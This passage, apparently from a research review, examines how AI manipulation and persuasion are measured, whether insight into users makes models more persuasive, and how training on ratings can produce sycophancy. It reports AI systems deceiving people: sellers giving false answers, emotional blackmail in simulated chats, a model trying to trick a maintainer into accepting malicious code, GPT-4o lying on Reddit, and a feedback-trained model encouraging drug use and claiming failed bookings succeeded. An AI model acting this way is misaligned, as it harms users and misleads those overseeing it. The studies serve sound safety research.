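This AI judge matched expert labels on about 95% of clear examples. On a set chosen to include difficult cases, it matched human labels only 57% of the time. The experts agreed little with either the AI judge (0.15) or laypeople (−0.05) on such cases, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. It may therefore be possible to count only the obvious cues.

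The list also has gaps. In the warranty case, the judge should catch the exaggerated fear in (c) and the guilt in (f). But none of the eight cues covers the flattery in (d) or the missing failure rate in (e), so a chatbot could repeatedly mislead customers by selecting facts and still have a propensity of zero.

### Results by subject and country

The table gives the share of people in each group who changed their view or acted, with the three countries combined. The percentages come from the study's counts.

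| Outcome | Cue group | Goal-only group | Card group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: belief strengthened | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Policy: belief flipped | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Policy: signed petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Policy: donated | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Finance: belief strengthened | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Finance: belief flipped | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Finance: asked for adviser | 20% | 19% | 17% |
| Finance: staked bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% |
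| Health: belief strengthened | 59% | 50% | 58% |
| Health: belief flipped | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Health: asked for adviser | 21% | 21% | 20% |
| Health: paid for trial | 11% | 10% | 10% |

The chatbots had their largest effects in finance. They changed beliefs more than actions. Of the actions, only petition signing and staking the bonus differed from those in the card group by more than chance could easily explain.

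In health, the goal-only chatbot strengthened fewer people's preferences than the cards did. The health cards were unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like reviews from people who had tried the supplements. Participants also rated the health chatbot as less helpful and more repetitive than the others. The difference between the finance and health results is therefore partly due to the cards, and it doesn't show that people are harder to manipulate about their health.

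Participants in India differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. In policy and health, participants in India were more likely to sign, consult or pay, but their beliefs were less likely to strengthen. British and American participants differed in only five of twelve comparisons. These comparisons pool the chatbot groups with the card group, so they may reflect how willing people in each country are to sign or donate in general, rather than how well Gemini persuades them. The differences are still a good reason not to assume that a result from Americans holds elsewhere.

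### Three times the cues, almost the same effect

In the policy experiments, 30.3% of replies to the cue group contained at least one manipulative cue, compared with 8.8% of replies to the goal-only group. If the cues were what moved people, the cue group should have moved much further than the goal-only group.

Among people whose existing view the model or cards supported, 56.2% of the cue group (371 of 660) came to hold that view more strongly, compared with 55.1% of the goal-only group (377 of 684) and 46.8% of the card group (312 of 666).

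Akbulut and colleagues report such results as odds ratios. The odds are the number of people who changed divided by the number who didn't, so for the cue group and the card group they are

371 / 289 ≈ 1.28 and 312 / 354 ≈ 0.88.

Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 1.46. The same calculation for the goal-only group gives 1.39. Both chatbots clearly did better than the cards, but using more than three times as many cues raised the share of people affected by only about one percentage point, which could easily be chance. (With groups of this size, a true difference of up to about six points could have gone unnoticed, so the cues may have had some effect.)

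Akbulut and colleagues conclude that propensity doesn't *consistently* predict efficacy. In three of the six comparisons of belief across the three subjects, one in finance and both in health, the cue group changed significantly more than the goal-only group. But the researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations, so it isn't known how many more cues the cue groups in finance and health saw. The ban on inventing things could also account for some of the difference, since the paper mentions it only for the goal-only group.

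Results for the individual cues were also mixed. People were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it maligned an out-group or cast doubt on other sources. These are only correlations, and the researchers didn't correct for how many they tested. A model might appeal to guilt because someone is already resisting, in which case the guilt didn't cause the resistance.

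This seriously limits tests that use only transcripts, but doesn't make them useless. A transcript can show that a model tried to frighten a customer with a false claim, which already violates Anthropic's constitution. But the EU's ban depends on how many customers changed their minds, and a transcript can't show that. If a developer trained a model to stop using the eight cues, the model might behave better but still influence people about as much as before.

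### What efficacy can't show

The efficacy measure has the opposite weakness, because it counts every change of mind, whatever caused it. Akbulut and colleagues call it "persuasive efficacy" because honest arguments may have contributed to those changes.

Influences other than the eight cues probably contributed a lot. About 91% of the replies to the goal-only group contained none of the cues, yet that group moved much further than the card group on policy. Some of the influence may have come from one-sided facts, which the judge didn't count, and some from good reasons. In finance, the researchers suggest that people may have engaged more deeply with the details by discussing them than by reading them on cards.

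People who changed their minds weren't necessarily worse off either, because both funds and both supplements were reasonable choices, unlike the harmful options in Sabour and colleagues' experiment. Researchers are limited in what they can do about this, since they can't ethically talk people into real harm.

A fourth group could have talked to a chatbot that argued openly for the same side, using accurate facts, including those that weakened its case. If this chatbot had moved people as far as the others did, manipulation would have added little. Another approach is to expose the tactics during the conversation, as Smith and colleagues did, and measure how much of the effect disappears. It is therefore reasonable to doubt that any single score of belief change can separate manipulation from rational persuasion, but a well-chosen comparison can still show how much a particular feature, such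 as concealment or false claims, adds to the effect.

### Do models have a stable tendency to manipulate?

A test of propensity would be more useful if models behaved consistently across tasks, so that one which misled customers would probably also mislead voters. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, looked for this consistency in six models, using 13,590 runs of six simulated tasks with no human participants. For example, the model played a seller answering a buyer's questions about a product, a negotiator who could overstate how much it valued something, or an email assistant with a hidden instruction to play down messages on a certain topic.

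The researchers varied whether the instructions forbade or permitted manipulation, what the model stood to gain, and how much manipulation would help. They then ranked the models on each of the first five tasks, using the runs that permitted manipulation, and compared the rankings for each pair of tasks. A rank correlation is 1 when two tasks put the models in the same order, −1 when the order is reversed, and around 0 when the orders are unrelated. The average correlation was 0.055, and four of the ten pairs had negative correlations.

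Gemini 3.1 Pro's results show that a model's behaviour can vary widely between tasks. When its instructions permitted manipulation, it kept almost everything for itself in a game about contributing to a common fund, and as a committee member it rated its favoured candidate far above comparable ones. But as a seller, it gave misleading or false answers to only 19% of the buyer's questions.

This is evidence against a stable tendency, but it comes from only six models. With so few, the correlation between rankings on two unrelated tasks would typically be about 0.45 above or below zero by chance. The tasks also measure different things. Contributing little to a common fund is selfish, but it isn't obviously manipulative, and the committee score came from a private rating made before any discussion. The debate task measured how far AI jurors changed their minds, which is closer to efficacy than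 to propensity. Rankings might agree more if every task measured attempts to mislead someone.

In the tasks about factual claims, including the sales task, manipulation depended most on how hard it was to succeed honestly. Sellers misled buyers more when the product was defective and the truth would lose the sale. Instructions and incentives mattered more in tasks about what a model would do, such as bargaining or sorting email. An inspector who tested the shop's assistant only on a good-value warranty might therefore wrongly conclude that it was honest.

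### Longer conversations

Judging a single reply can also mislead, because manipulation may build up gradually. In *CogManip*, Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) had 13 models talk to a simulated user for four turns in each of 1,000 scenarios about consumer choices, emotional support and other matters. They gave each model a hidden target and a description of the user's weaknesses. An AI judge then read the conversation and the reasoning the model wrote before each reply, and scored 15 manipulation strategies from 0 to 10.

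Models tended to blur or reframe the issue early in the conversations, invent facts or authorities in the middle, and encourage dependence or use emotional blackmail towards the end. A test that stopped after one reply would miss much of this, and four turns may still be too few to test a companion chatbot that someone talks to every day.

Yue and colleagues also report that the more a model manipulated, the less the simulated user resisted, with a correlation of −0.89. That seems to contradict the Google DeepMind result, but the experiment's design partly produced the correlation. The prompt for the simulated user gave it a 30–60% chance of wavering whenever the model targeted its weaknesses. The same judge scored both the manipulation and the resistance, and was told not to give zeros lightly and to treat even one extra empathetic sentence as possible manipulation.

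Human annotators scored 1,680 of the conversations. After the researchers adjusted for how strict each annotator was, the human and AI scores correlated at 0.46. That is far better than chance, but the variation in one set of scores accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the other.

### Do different tests agree?

Imperfect tests might still be trustworthy if several of them picked out the same models. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) adapted nine published automated tests to a common setup and ran them on the same 15 models. Some tests involved honest persuasion, such as winning support for a view on a social issue. In others, the model had to play a con artist seeking donations, defend a false claim, or trick another model into saying a secret codeword.

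Seven different models came first on at least one test. Among the eight tests that gave reliable results, the average rank correlation between tests was only 0.25. The five tests of rational persuasion agreed moderately with one another (0.56), but the three tests of manipulation hardly agreed (0.03). The tests also agreed less about the five most advanced models, where regulators most need agreement, than about the ten smaller models that the researchers ran themselves (average correlations of zero and 0.35).

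This is partly because models refuse some tasks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 refused every codeword game, which counts as no persuasion, although it ranked in the top two on four of the five rational tests. Some refusals were indirect. When asked to argue for a false claim, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the claim 64% of the time. When it did argue as instructed, it convinced the simulated reader 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the median model.

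A low score on a test of manipulation may mean that a model is unable to manipulate people or that it refuses to. The two cases call for different precautions, because anyone who found a way around the refusals would have a very persuasive model. Dementaviciute and colleagues recommend reporting refusals separately, which seems the easiest improvement for any developer to make.

The division between rational and manipulative tests is uncertain. The researchers tried many ways of grouping the tests, and after correction for this, the pattern could be due to chance. In one test, the model persuades a reluctant character to agree to a harmless request, with 15 manipulative strategies available. The researchers classified this as rational persuasion, but someone who judged by the method instead of the request could reasonably disagree.

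Even two tests in the same report can rank models differently. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, assesses "persuasion and manipulation" by having models persuade other models. Of the ten models tested, ByteDance's Doubao had the lowest success rate at shifting a simulated voter's attitude (82.2%) and the highest at manipulating votes (94.4%). Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest success rate on attitudes (about 98.8%) but came seventh on votes.

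### Can simulated users stand in for people?

Most of these newer tests replace people with language models, which are cheap and can't be harmed by deception. Researchers can therefore run tests, such as the con-artist game, that would be hard to justify with human victims.

The Google DeepMind researchers also generated policy conversations with simulated participants, which allows a rare comparison with real ones. The model used cues in 64.5% of its replies when instructed to and in 22.3% when it had only a goal, more than double the rates with real people. With no goal except to help the simulated participants decide, it used cues in 1.9%. Akbulut and colleagues think that real and simulated participants probably behave differently in conversation. They also say they could prompt the model more aggressively because no real people were involved, which might explain part of the gap. The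 simulation therefore ranked the two kinds of instruction correctly but was a poor guide to the rates with real people.

Simulated users are less convincing as evidence of who changes their mind. In CogManip, emotional blackmail, which includes amplifying fear, was the tactic most strongly linked with simulated users giving in. Among real people in the Google DeepMind study, appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change. The two studies define their tactics differently, but a simulated user prompted to waver when the model targets its weaknesses can't show whether real people might resist more instead.

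How easily a simulated user is persuaded also depends on its training. Liu and colleagues used records of human behaviour to train a small model to resist persuasion, which cut its average change of opinion by 62%. Any model trying to persuade it would have looked much less dangerous after that training, even if the persuading model was the same.

When Dementaviciute and colleagues used a different simulated user in two of their tests, the rankings stayed fairly similar, with correlations of 0.77 and 0.83. But two language models can agree with each other and both differ from people. The same researchers report that automated tests have matched human judgements well when scoring arguments, but have had mixed results when measuring changes in belief or behaviour. A developer could sensibly use simulated users to find out whether a model will try to manipulate, and then test the worrying cases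 on people, within ethical limits.

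## Whether understanding a person makes a model more persuasive

Experiments with simulated users can't show whether psychological insight makes a model better at persuading real people. Chen and colleagues claim that it does, because the model can tailor its strategy to each person.

The insight view holds that understanding a person makes a model more persuasive, because different things move different people. A student with no savings may dread a £250 laptop repair bill, while her flatmate can afford the bill but can't face a week without a laptop. A good salesman works out what kind of customer he is talking to, picks an appeal that fits, and drops it if it isn't working. A chatbot can't see its user's face, but it reads every word she types, and one with a memory may have months of conversations about her job, health and family.

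The rival "information view" is that models persuade mainly by supplying information, and that insight into the person adds little. For example, repair bills matter to nearly everyone who buys a laptop, so a model can bring them up without knowing much about the customer. A model can also write several hundred words in a second, so it can mention ten considerations without knowing which of them the customer cares about.

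If chatbots persuade mainly through insight into their users, a regulator could protect people from unwanted persuasion, as well as from snooping, by limiting what chatbots can learn or remember about them. If chatbots persuade mainly through the information they give, such limits would do little to reduce unwanted persuasion, and it would be more useful to check whether the information is true.

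### How well do models read people?

Models score higher than people on written tests about emotions. Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave five standard tests to six models, including ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3, in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*. The models averaged 81% correct, compared with 56% for people in the studies that first validated the tests. All six models are now old, so current ones may well score higher.

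The results on theory of mind are more mixed. In the classic test, Sally puts a marble in a basket, someone moves it to a box while she isn't looking, and the test-taker has to say where Sally will look for it. Models can solve written versions of this puzzle, but in some studies slight changes to the story sharply reduced their accuracy. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that a model can pass a test designed for people without having a robust form of the underlying skill. It describes a harder test on which GPT-4o scored only slightly above chance, and another on which even strong models lagged behind people, particularly in understanding false beliefs.

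In these tests, the model also only observes people and doesn't try to influence them. Moore, Cooper and colleagues point out in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025) that one can predict where Sally will look from the rule that people look for things where they last saw them, without considering her beliefs. Persuading someone is harder, because it requires finding out what they believe and want and then working out what to say to change that.

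A chatbot may not need to be good at inferring personal facts if users tell it those facts. King's College London's *AI Chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* (2025) reports that chatbots designed to draw out personal facts could get users to reveal up to 12.5 times more of them. So a model can probably learn a good deal about its users even if it scores poorly on the Sally-Anne test of false belief.

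### Messages written for one person

Several well-known experiments suggest that knowing about a person helps a model persuade them. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) summarises two of them. Sandra Matz and colleagues found in four studies, reported in 2024, that messages ChatGPT had matched to people's psychological profiles worked better than untailored messages. In a 2025 paper, Francesco Salvi and colleagues found that when GPT-4 had demographic information about the person it was debating, it was more persuasive than a human debater about two-thirds of the time.

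The two-thirds figure compares a well-briefed GPT-4 with a human, so it doesn't show how much of the advantage came from the briefing. People can also think a message is persuasive without being persuaded by it. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) describes the studies in this group, including those by Matz and Salvi, as showing that people *perceive* personalised messages as more persuasive. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites experiments in which chatbots asked people to give to charity. Varying the chatbot's emotional language or personality changed trust and empathy, but didn't consistently change what people gave.

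*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* also reports two new donation experiments. In both, appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones, which is roughly what the insight view predicts. The gain from tailoring appeals correctly was less reliable, since personalised appeals raised more money than generic ones in the second experiment but not in the first.

Some effects of personalisation may only appear with repetition. *Personality as Relational Infrastructure* (2026) describes a trial of messages encouraging people to exercise. A model wrote some of the messages using the recipient's scores on the "Big Five" personality traits, such as extraversion. Individually, these messages got no better ratings than the others. But people who received a larger share of them rated the messages as more personalised and appropriate overall. These ratings are opinions of the messages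 and don't show whether people exercised more.

The other experiments on AI persuasion are of limited help here. According to *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), most of them give everyone the same generic message, and they almost never measure the psychological process behind a change of mind.

### What 91,000 conversations about politics showed

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of personalisation. In the study, 76,977 UK adults had about 91,000 conversations with 19 models about political issues such as healthcare or immigration, lasting nine minutes on average. The model argued for a set position, and participants rated their agreement with it before and after the conversation.

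The researchers tried three ways of personalising the conversation. In the simplest, they put the participant's starting opinion, and their explanation of it, in the model's prompt. In another, they trained the model on earlier persuasive conversations, along with each person's opinion and explanation, and nine facts about them, such as age, gender and party. In the most elaborate, a second model used all these details to choose the reply it predicted would persuade the person most.

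Personalisation added an average of 0.43 percentage points to the effect of a conversation, less than other changes did, and none of the three methods ever added more than one point.

| Change | Extra persuasion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Personalising the conversation | 0.43 |
| Using ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, compared with just telling it to be persuasive | 2.29 |
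| Having a second model pick the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.32 |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |

The two versions of GPT-4o are probably about the same size, so the last row mostly reflects differences in how OpenAI trained the model after its initial training on text.

The researchers also compared eight persuasion strategies, and these results too fit poorly with the view that insight into a person makes a model more persuasive. Models moved people by 10.6 points when told to use facts and evidence, compared with 8.3 points when simply told to be persuasive. Two other strategies, both of which depend heavily on understanding the listener, did worse than that basic instruction. They were moral reframing, which puts the case in terms of values the listener already holds, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader asks about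 the listener's experiences and listens without judging.

The number of checkable factual claims did predict persuasion. Across the eight strategies, each additional claim per conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

Fact-checking rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate overall, but the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When instructed to use facts and evidence, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was accurate only 62% of the time, compared with 78% under the other strategies. The false claims seem to be a by-product of making so many claims, since telling a model to fabricate information didn't make it significantly more persuasive. The UK AI Security Institute's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that models may run out of reliable facts and start using weaker material. So the information view doesn't imply that models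 change minds by rational persuasion, because many of the claims a model makes may be wrong.

There are two reasons not to read the 0.43 points as the total value of insight. First, every model in the experiment could read what the participant typed, so the figure measures what extra details added to whatever the model had already picked up from the conversation. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message it had written. Part of that advantage may come from adapting to the person's replies, though a conversation also has room for more claims.

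The other reason concerns the second model that picked the replies. Its job was to predict how far each possible reply would change the person's mind, given the conversation so far. That is close to what "psychological insight" means here, at least the part about predicting reactions, even without any personal details. For the open models it added 2.32 points, but it raised the number of claims by only 1.15 per conversation. At 0.3 points each, the extra claims would account for only about

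1.15 × 0.3 ≈ 0.35 points.

This calculation is rough, because the 0.3 comes from comparing strategies and may not apply here. The remaining two points may also come from replies that would have worked on anyone. Still, the result allows for a larger effect from insight than the personalisation figure suggests.

### Slowing the chatbot down

If models are more persuasive because they write more, they should lose their advantage when they have to write less. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tests this in one of its four experiments, which together cover 18,978 conversations. It compares several leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with human persuaders who had good reason to try hard.

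The best of these were 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the political positions they expected to argue best, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI still moved people several points further than the debaters did. The researchers then invited the debaters back, and 43 of them had about eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI, see how far each earlier conversation had shifted the other person, and look up what the AI would have written in their place.

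The researchers also made a restricted version of the AI that had to write about as briefly and as slowly as the debaters did.

| Persuader | Average words per message | Average delay | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | 6.0 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.1 |
| Handicapped AI | 55 | 92 seconds | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under a second | – |

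The handicap removed the AI's lead over the coached debaters and cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. The number of *accurate* claims predicted persuasion less well. People seemed largely unable to recognize false claims, since the share of them in a conversation had almost no relation to whether people felt their partner had made things up.

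This is the best evidence for the information view, but it doesn't entirely rule out a role for insight. A model that can write only about 51 words has less room both for facts and for responding to what someone has told it. People who talked to the restricted AI rated its arguments about 12 points weaker on a 100-point scale, and they also felt less understood, by about 7 points.

The debaters' own numbers are odd, too. Coaching raised their claims per conversation by about 1.6, or 54%, which implies that they went from roughly three claims to four and a half. So they tied with an AI that made more than twice as many claims as they did. If the logarithm of the number of claims were all that mattered, then tripling the claims from 12 to 37, which went with a gain of 4.2 points, would imply that the handicapped AI should have beaten the debaters by about

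4.2 × ln(12 / 4.6) / ln(37 / 12) ≈ 3.6 points.

The AI was no more persuasive than the debaters, who may have chosen better arguments or read the other person better. A statistical comparison across all the groups gives weak evidence in the same direction. With the number of claims held equal, human persuaders did 1.4 points better than AI, although that could be due to chance.

It also matters why making more claims persuades people. Each claim might add a little weight, or a long list might impress people who don't examine it, which is Petty and Cacioppo's peripheral route. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that a persuader who makes more claims might also be more likely to hit on the argument the listener finds most convincing, so that volume substitutes for insight. Knowing the customer would then help a lot with a one-line notification, which has no room for the range of arguments a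 model can try in 300 words. The experiments so far can't distinguish these explanations.

### A listener that only insight can persuade

Moore and colleagues invented MindGames, a game in which a persuader can't reliably win without understanding the listener. The persuader tries to get the listener to choose one of three proposals. In one scenario, the proposals are policies on AI, and each may affect the speed of development, safety and public trust. The listener likes some of these effects, dislikes others, and doesn't know four of the facts about what the proposals would do.

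The listener in the original version is a simple bot. It switches to the persuader's proposal if the persuader reveals the right two facts, but it chooses a different proposal if it has all the facts. It ignores flattery and rhetoric, and it states its information and preferences only when asked. In half of the games the persuader had to find these out, and in the other half the screen displayed them.

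In the 2025 study, people beat OpenAI's o1-preview by 11 percentage points when the bot's mental states were hidden, but lost to the model by a wide margin when they were revealed. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore et al., 2026) repeated the test with a newer model, o3, then replaced the bot with people who either played a role with assigned preferences or acted on their own preferences.

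| Listener | Listener's views | Human persuaders succeeded | o3 succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | Hidden | 29% | 6% |
| Bot | Shown | 22% | 65% |
| Person playing a role | Hidden | 34% | 51% |
| Person playing a role | Shown | 35% | 66% |
| Person with their own views | Hidden | 37% | 43% |
| Person with their own views | Shown | 54% | 94% |

When persuading the hidden bot, o3 did no better than a persuader who reveals facts at random. It asked fewer questions than human persuaders did and revealed about twice as many facts. Yet when persuading real people, it did at least as well as human persuaders, even though it asked less than one question per game about what the other person knew or wanted.

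Moore and colleagues conclude that a model can persuade people without the kind of theory of mind needed to persuade the bot. Part of the reason is that people are more helpful than the bot, since they volunteer what they care about and may go along with the persuader when two proposals look equally good. People also seemed to tolerate being given many facts, including ones that filled no gap in their knowledge. These findings fit the information view.

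But the bottom row of the table supports the insight view. When o3 could see people's answers to a survey about their preferences, its success rate rose from 43% to 94%, a far bigger change than any personalisation effect in the political studies, though the two scales aren't comparable. The result is shaky because the figures come from only 23 and 18 games. Moore and colleagues had excluded more than half of the games in that experiment, mostly because the listener's first choice didn't match their survey answers. With looser exclusions, the improvement was no longer statistically significant.

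If the result holds up, o3 was good at using insight into a person but bad at acquiring it. That would be little comfort, because a model that remembers past conversations with someone doesn't need to acquire it. OpenAI's o3 also dates from April 2025, and current models may ask better questions. Moore and colleagues accept that its failure with the bot could reflect trouble with planning several steps ahead, or with a conversation partner that reveals so little, rather than a lack of insight.

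### Do perceptive people persuade better?

People were trying to understand each other long before chatbots existed, so if understanding someone made a persuader much more effective, one might expect to see that effect in human persuaders.

MindGames offers some support. Human scores with the hidden bot fell into two clusters, with some people never persuading it in up to five attempts and others persuading it most or all of the time. So some people clearly have more of the relevant skill than others when only insight will work. Yet showing people exactly what the bot knew and wanted didn't make them significantly better at the game, which suggests that many had trouble using this knowledge, not just getting it.

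The experiments with experts give less support to the view that understanding a person makes a persuader more effective. In 71% of the conversations with human persuaders, the persuader reported relying more on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and careful listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones. The professional canvassers in the study, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations with the public, did slightly worse than the best performers from an online contest for ordinary people.

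Hackenburg and colleagues also let canvassers raise money for Save the Children, a charity their firm had worked with for years. Compared with people who had chatted about something else, those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7p more of a £1 bonus, and those who talked to the AI gave about 21p more. Participants rated the AI as more empathetic than the canvassers. But typing probably doesn't suit canvassers, and much of their skill may depend on faces and voices.

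Being good at reading people is also different from being willing to use that skill against them. The nurse who moves a patient's glass needs some insight into his habits, and a con man needs some insight into people to choose his victim.

MindGames does connect insight with one sort of manipulation, although its designers present it as a test of persuasion. A persuader wins against the bot by revealing two helpful facts and holding back others that would lead it to a better choice. This is the one-sided selection of facts in reply (e), which is trickery on Noggle's account. So the people who read the bot well were better at misleading it with true statements. Human listeners weren't necessarily harmed. In the role-playing version, they almost never chose worse than the bot would have with the same information, and in about a fifth of games they chose better.

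### Persuasion outside the laboratory

Whichever view is right, laboratory experiments may overstate how persuasive models are. Linch's best guess in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (2026), written for the research organisation Forethought, is that AI's overall persuasiveness lies between that of a typical person and that of a typical professional persuader, which is lower than the experiments imply. Linch gives more weight to the apparent scarcity of large effects outside the laboratory, and notes that the charity experiment involved donations of less than a pound.

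One obstacle is getting people to listen at all. Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that this is harder than being persuasive. Researchers pay participants to sit through a political argument with a chatbot, but few people would do it in their free time.

Persuasive effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

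Experiments may also understate the danger, because ethics boards wouldn't normally approve some of the tactics open to a real manipulator. Linch describes a covert study in which researchers in Zurich had GPT-4o post on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Its accounts seem to have changed more minds than about 98% of the forum's users, partly by lying. One posed as a rape victim and another as a trauma counsellor. The UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) also mentions that, in the institute's own testing, a model working on a cybersecurity challenge tried to trick the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code.

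The point about attention applies best to political campaigns and much less to assistants that people choose to use every day. The laptop customer, for example, opened the chat because she wanted advice. Companion chatbots don't have to compete for their users' attention, and they also learn the most about them.

### Would months of conversation change the answer?

People who think that understanding a person makes a model more persuasive can fairly reply that short political chats are a poor test of their view. In the largest study, the personal details were only an opinion, a reason for it and some demographic facts. Knowing that someone is 34 and votes Labour gives much less insight into her than knowing that she lies awake over her mother's illness and tends to agree to things when she's tired. Insight may also add little on political issues, because the same few arguments matter to most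 people, whereas a decision to change jobs or lend money to a brother depends much more on the person.

Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that all their persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to, and that messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective. They also don't know whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up. Trust and attachment might grow along with the model's knowledge of the person over those weeks, which makes the effect of that knowledge harder to isolate.

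The reply is reasonable, but so far it only justifies withholding judgement, because nobody has yet shown that months of accumulated insight make a model much more persuasive. The information view has a good deal of direct evidence, although it comes from conversations of about ten minutes.

An experiment to settle this question would have to vary how well the model knows the person, keep the amount of information the same, and run for weeks. Suppose people use an assistant for anything they like every day for six weeks, and in the last two weeks it tries to interest them in swimming rather than running. Both choices are harmless, and people have different reasons for each. The researchers would randomly assign participants to an assistant that remembers their conversations, one that remembers nothing between sessions, or one given an invented profile of them. The last group would show whether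 seeming to know someone is enough to make the assistant more persuasive.

Every assistant would use the same list of checked facts and mention the same number of them in messages of the same length, but it could choose which facts to mention and how to present them. Each week, the researchers would ask the model to predict the person's answers to a few questions, to confirm that the assistant with a memory understood its users better. They would record what people chose, whether they went swimming, and whether they were still going three months later.

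The cost depends on how large an effect one wants to be able to see. For a good chance of detecting a difference between two groups, a common rule of thumb is that each needs about 16 × (spread ÷ difference)² people. If ratings of interest in swimming typically vary by 20 points between people, detecting a two-point advantage would take

16 × (20 / 2)² = 1,600 people in each group,

which is expensive over six weeks but possible. Detecting an advantage of 0.43 points, the size of the personalisation effect in politics, would take about 35,000 people per group. But an effect that small wouldn't do much for the insight view anyway.

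If the insight view is right, the assistant with a memory should become more persuasive than the others over the weeks, and if the information view is right, persuasion should stay roughly equal across the groups. It would be worth adding a group whose assistant has a memory but must use the same facts as the others, so that it can tailor only the wording. If memory helped only when the assistant could choose its facts, then insight would be helping it find the reasons that matter to each person, as a good adviser does. If memory helped just as much with identical facts, the extra persuasion would come from the wording and would be harder to call advice.

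## Whether understanding a person makes a model more sycophantic

Sycophancy is easier than persuasion because the model only has to find out what the user already thinks and agree with it, rather than change her mind. Insight could therefore matter more for sycophancy than it seems to for persuasion. Chen and colleagues put sycophancy first among the risks they expect psychological insight to increase, but they don't explain how.

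### Why training could reward flattery

The usual explanation for sycophancy is that developers train models on people's ratings, and people often rate agreement highly. But a model can only agree with a view it has detected, and insight into a person can help it detect their views.

Suppose a user has quarrelled with her sister and asks a chatbot who was in the wrong. Both of them were, but the user has decided that one of them was entirely to blame, and she doesn't say which. She gives a thumbs-up to the correct answer with probability 0.6 and to flattery that matches her view with probability 0.7. If the flattery misses, for example by blaming her sister when she blames herself, the probability is only 0.3. (These numbers are invented.) If the model guesses her view correctly with probability *p*, flattery earns on average

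0.7*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*) = 0.3 + 0.4*p*.

Flattery earns more than the 0.6 for a correct answer only if *p*, the model's chance of guessing right, is above 0.75. If the model guesses at random, *p* is 0.5 and flattery earns 0.5, so training favours the correct answer. If the model remembers her earlier complaints about her sister and guesses right 90% of the time, flattery earns 0.66 and training favours flattery. Better insight has made an honest model flattering under the same reward scheme.

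But if the user writes "My sister was completely out of order, wasn't she?", *p* is close to 1 for any model that understands the sentence. Many sycophancy tests likewise state the mistaken belief in the question. Insight should matter mainly when people don't state their views, or when the model has to judge how they would take a correction.

The example also assumes that people prefer flattery to a correct answer. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined this assumption in three large sets of human ratings. They had a language model score how far each reply went along with the user. In all three sets, the most common result was a tie between the preferred reply and the rejected one. When one reply was more agreeable, people chose it about 59% of the time in two sets and 52% in the third. Much of this preference was for agreement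 with true claims.

So raters' preference for agreement is weaker than the usual explanation suggests, and it depends on who is rating. When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, voters on the public website Chatbot Arena preferred the more agreeable reply to the less agreeable one by 23 percentage points. In the Community Alignment dataset, annotators from five countries slightly preferred the less agreeable reply.

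A weak preference for flattery in the ratings may still be enough to make a model sycophantic. In the quarrel example, if flattery earned 0.61 and honesty 0.60, a model that learned perfectly from its ratings would flatter every time.

### Learning whom to flatter

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that training on ratings can teach a model to treat people differently. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The conversations covered therapy, travel bookings, advice about risky decisions, and politics. When all the simulated users rewarded bad behaviour, the model learned within a few rounds to encourage drug use and to tell users that failed bookings had succeeded.

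In another version of the therapy conversations, only some users approved when the model encouraged a harmful habit, and the rest preferred sensible advice. The first group's descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when this group was 2% of users, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice.

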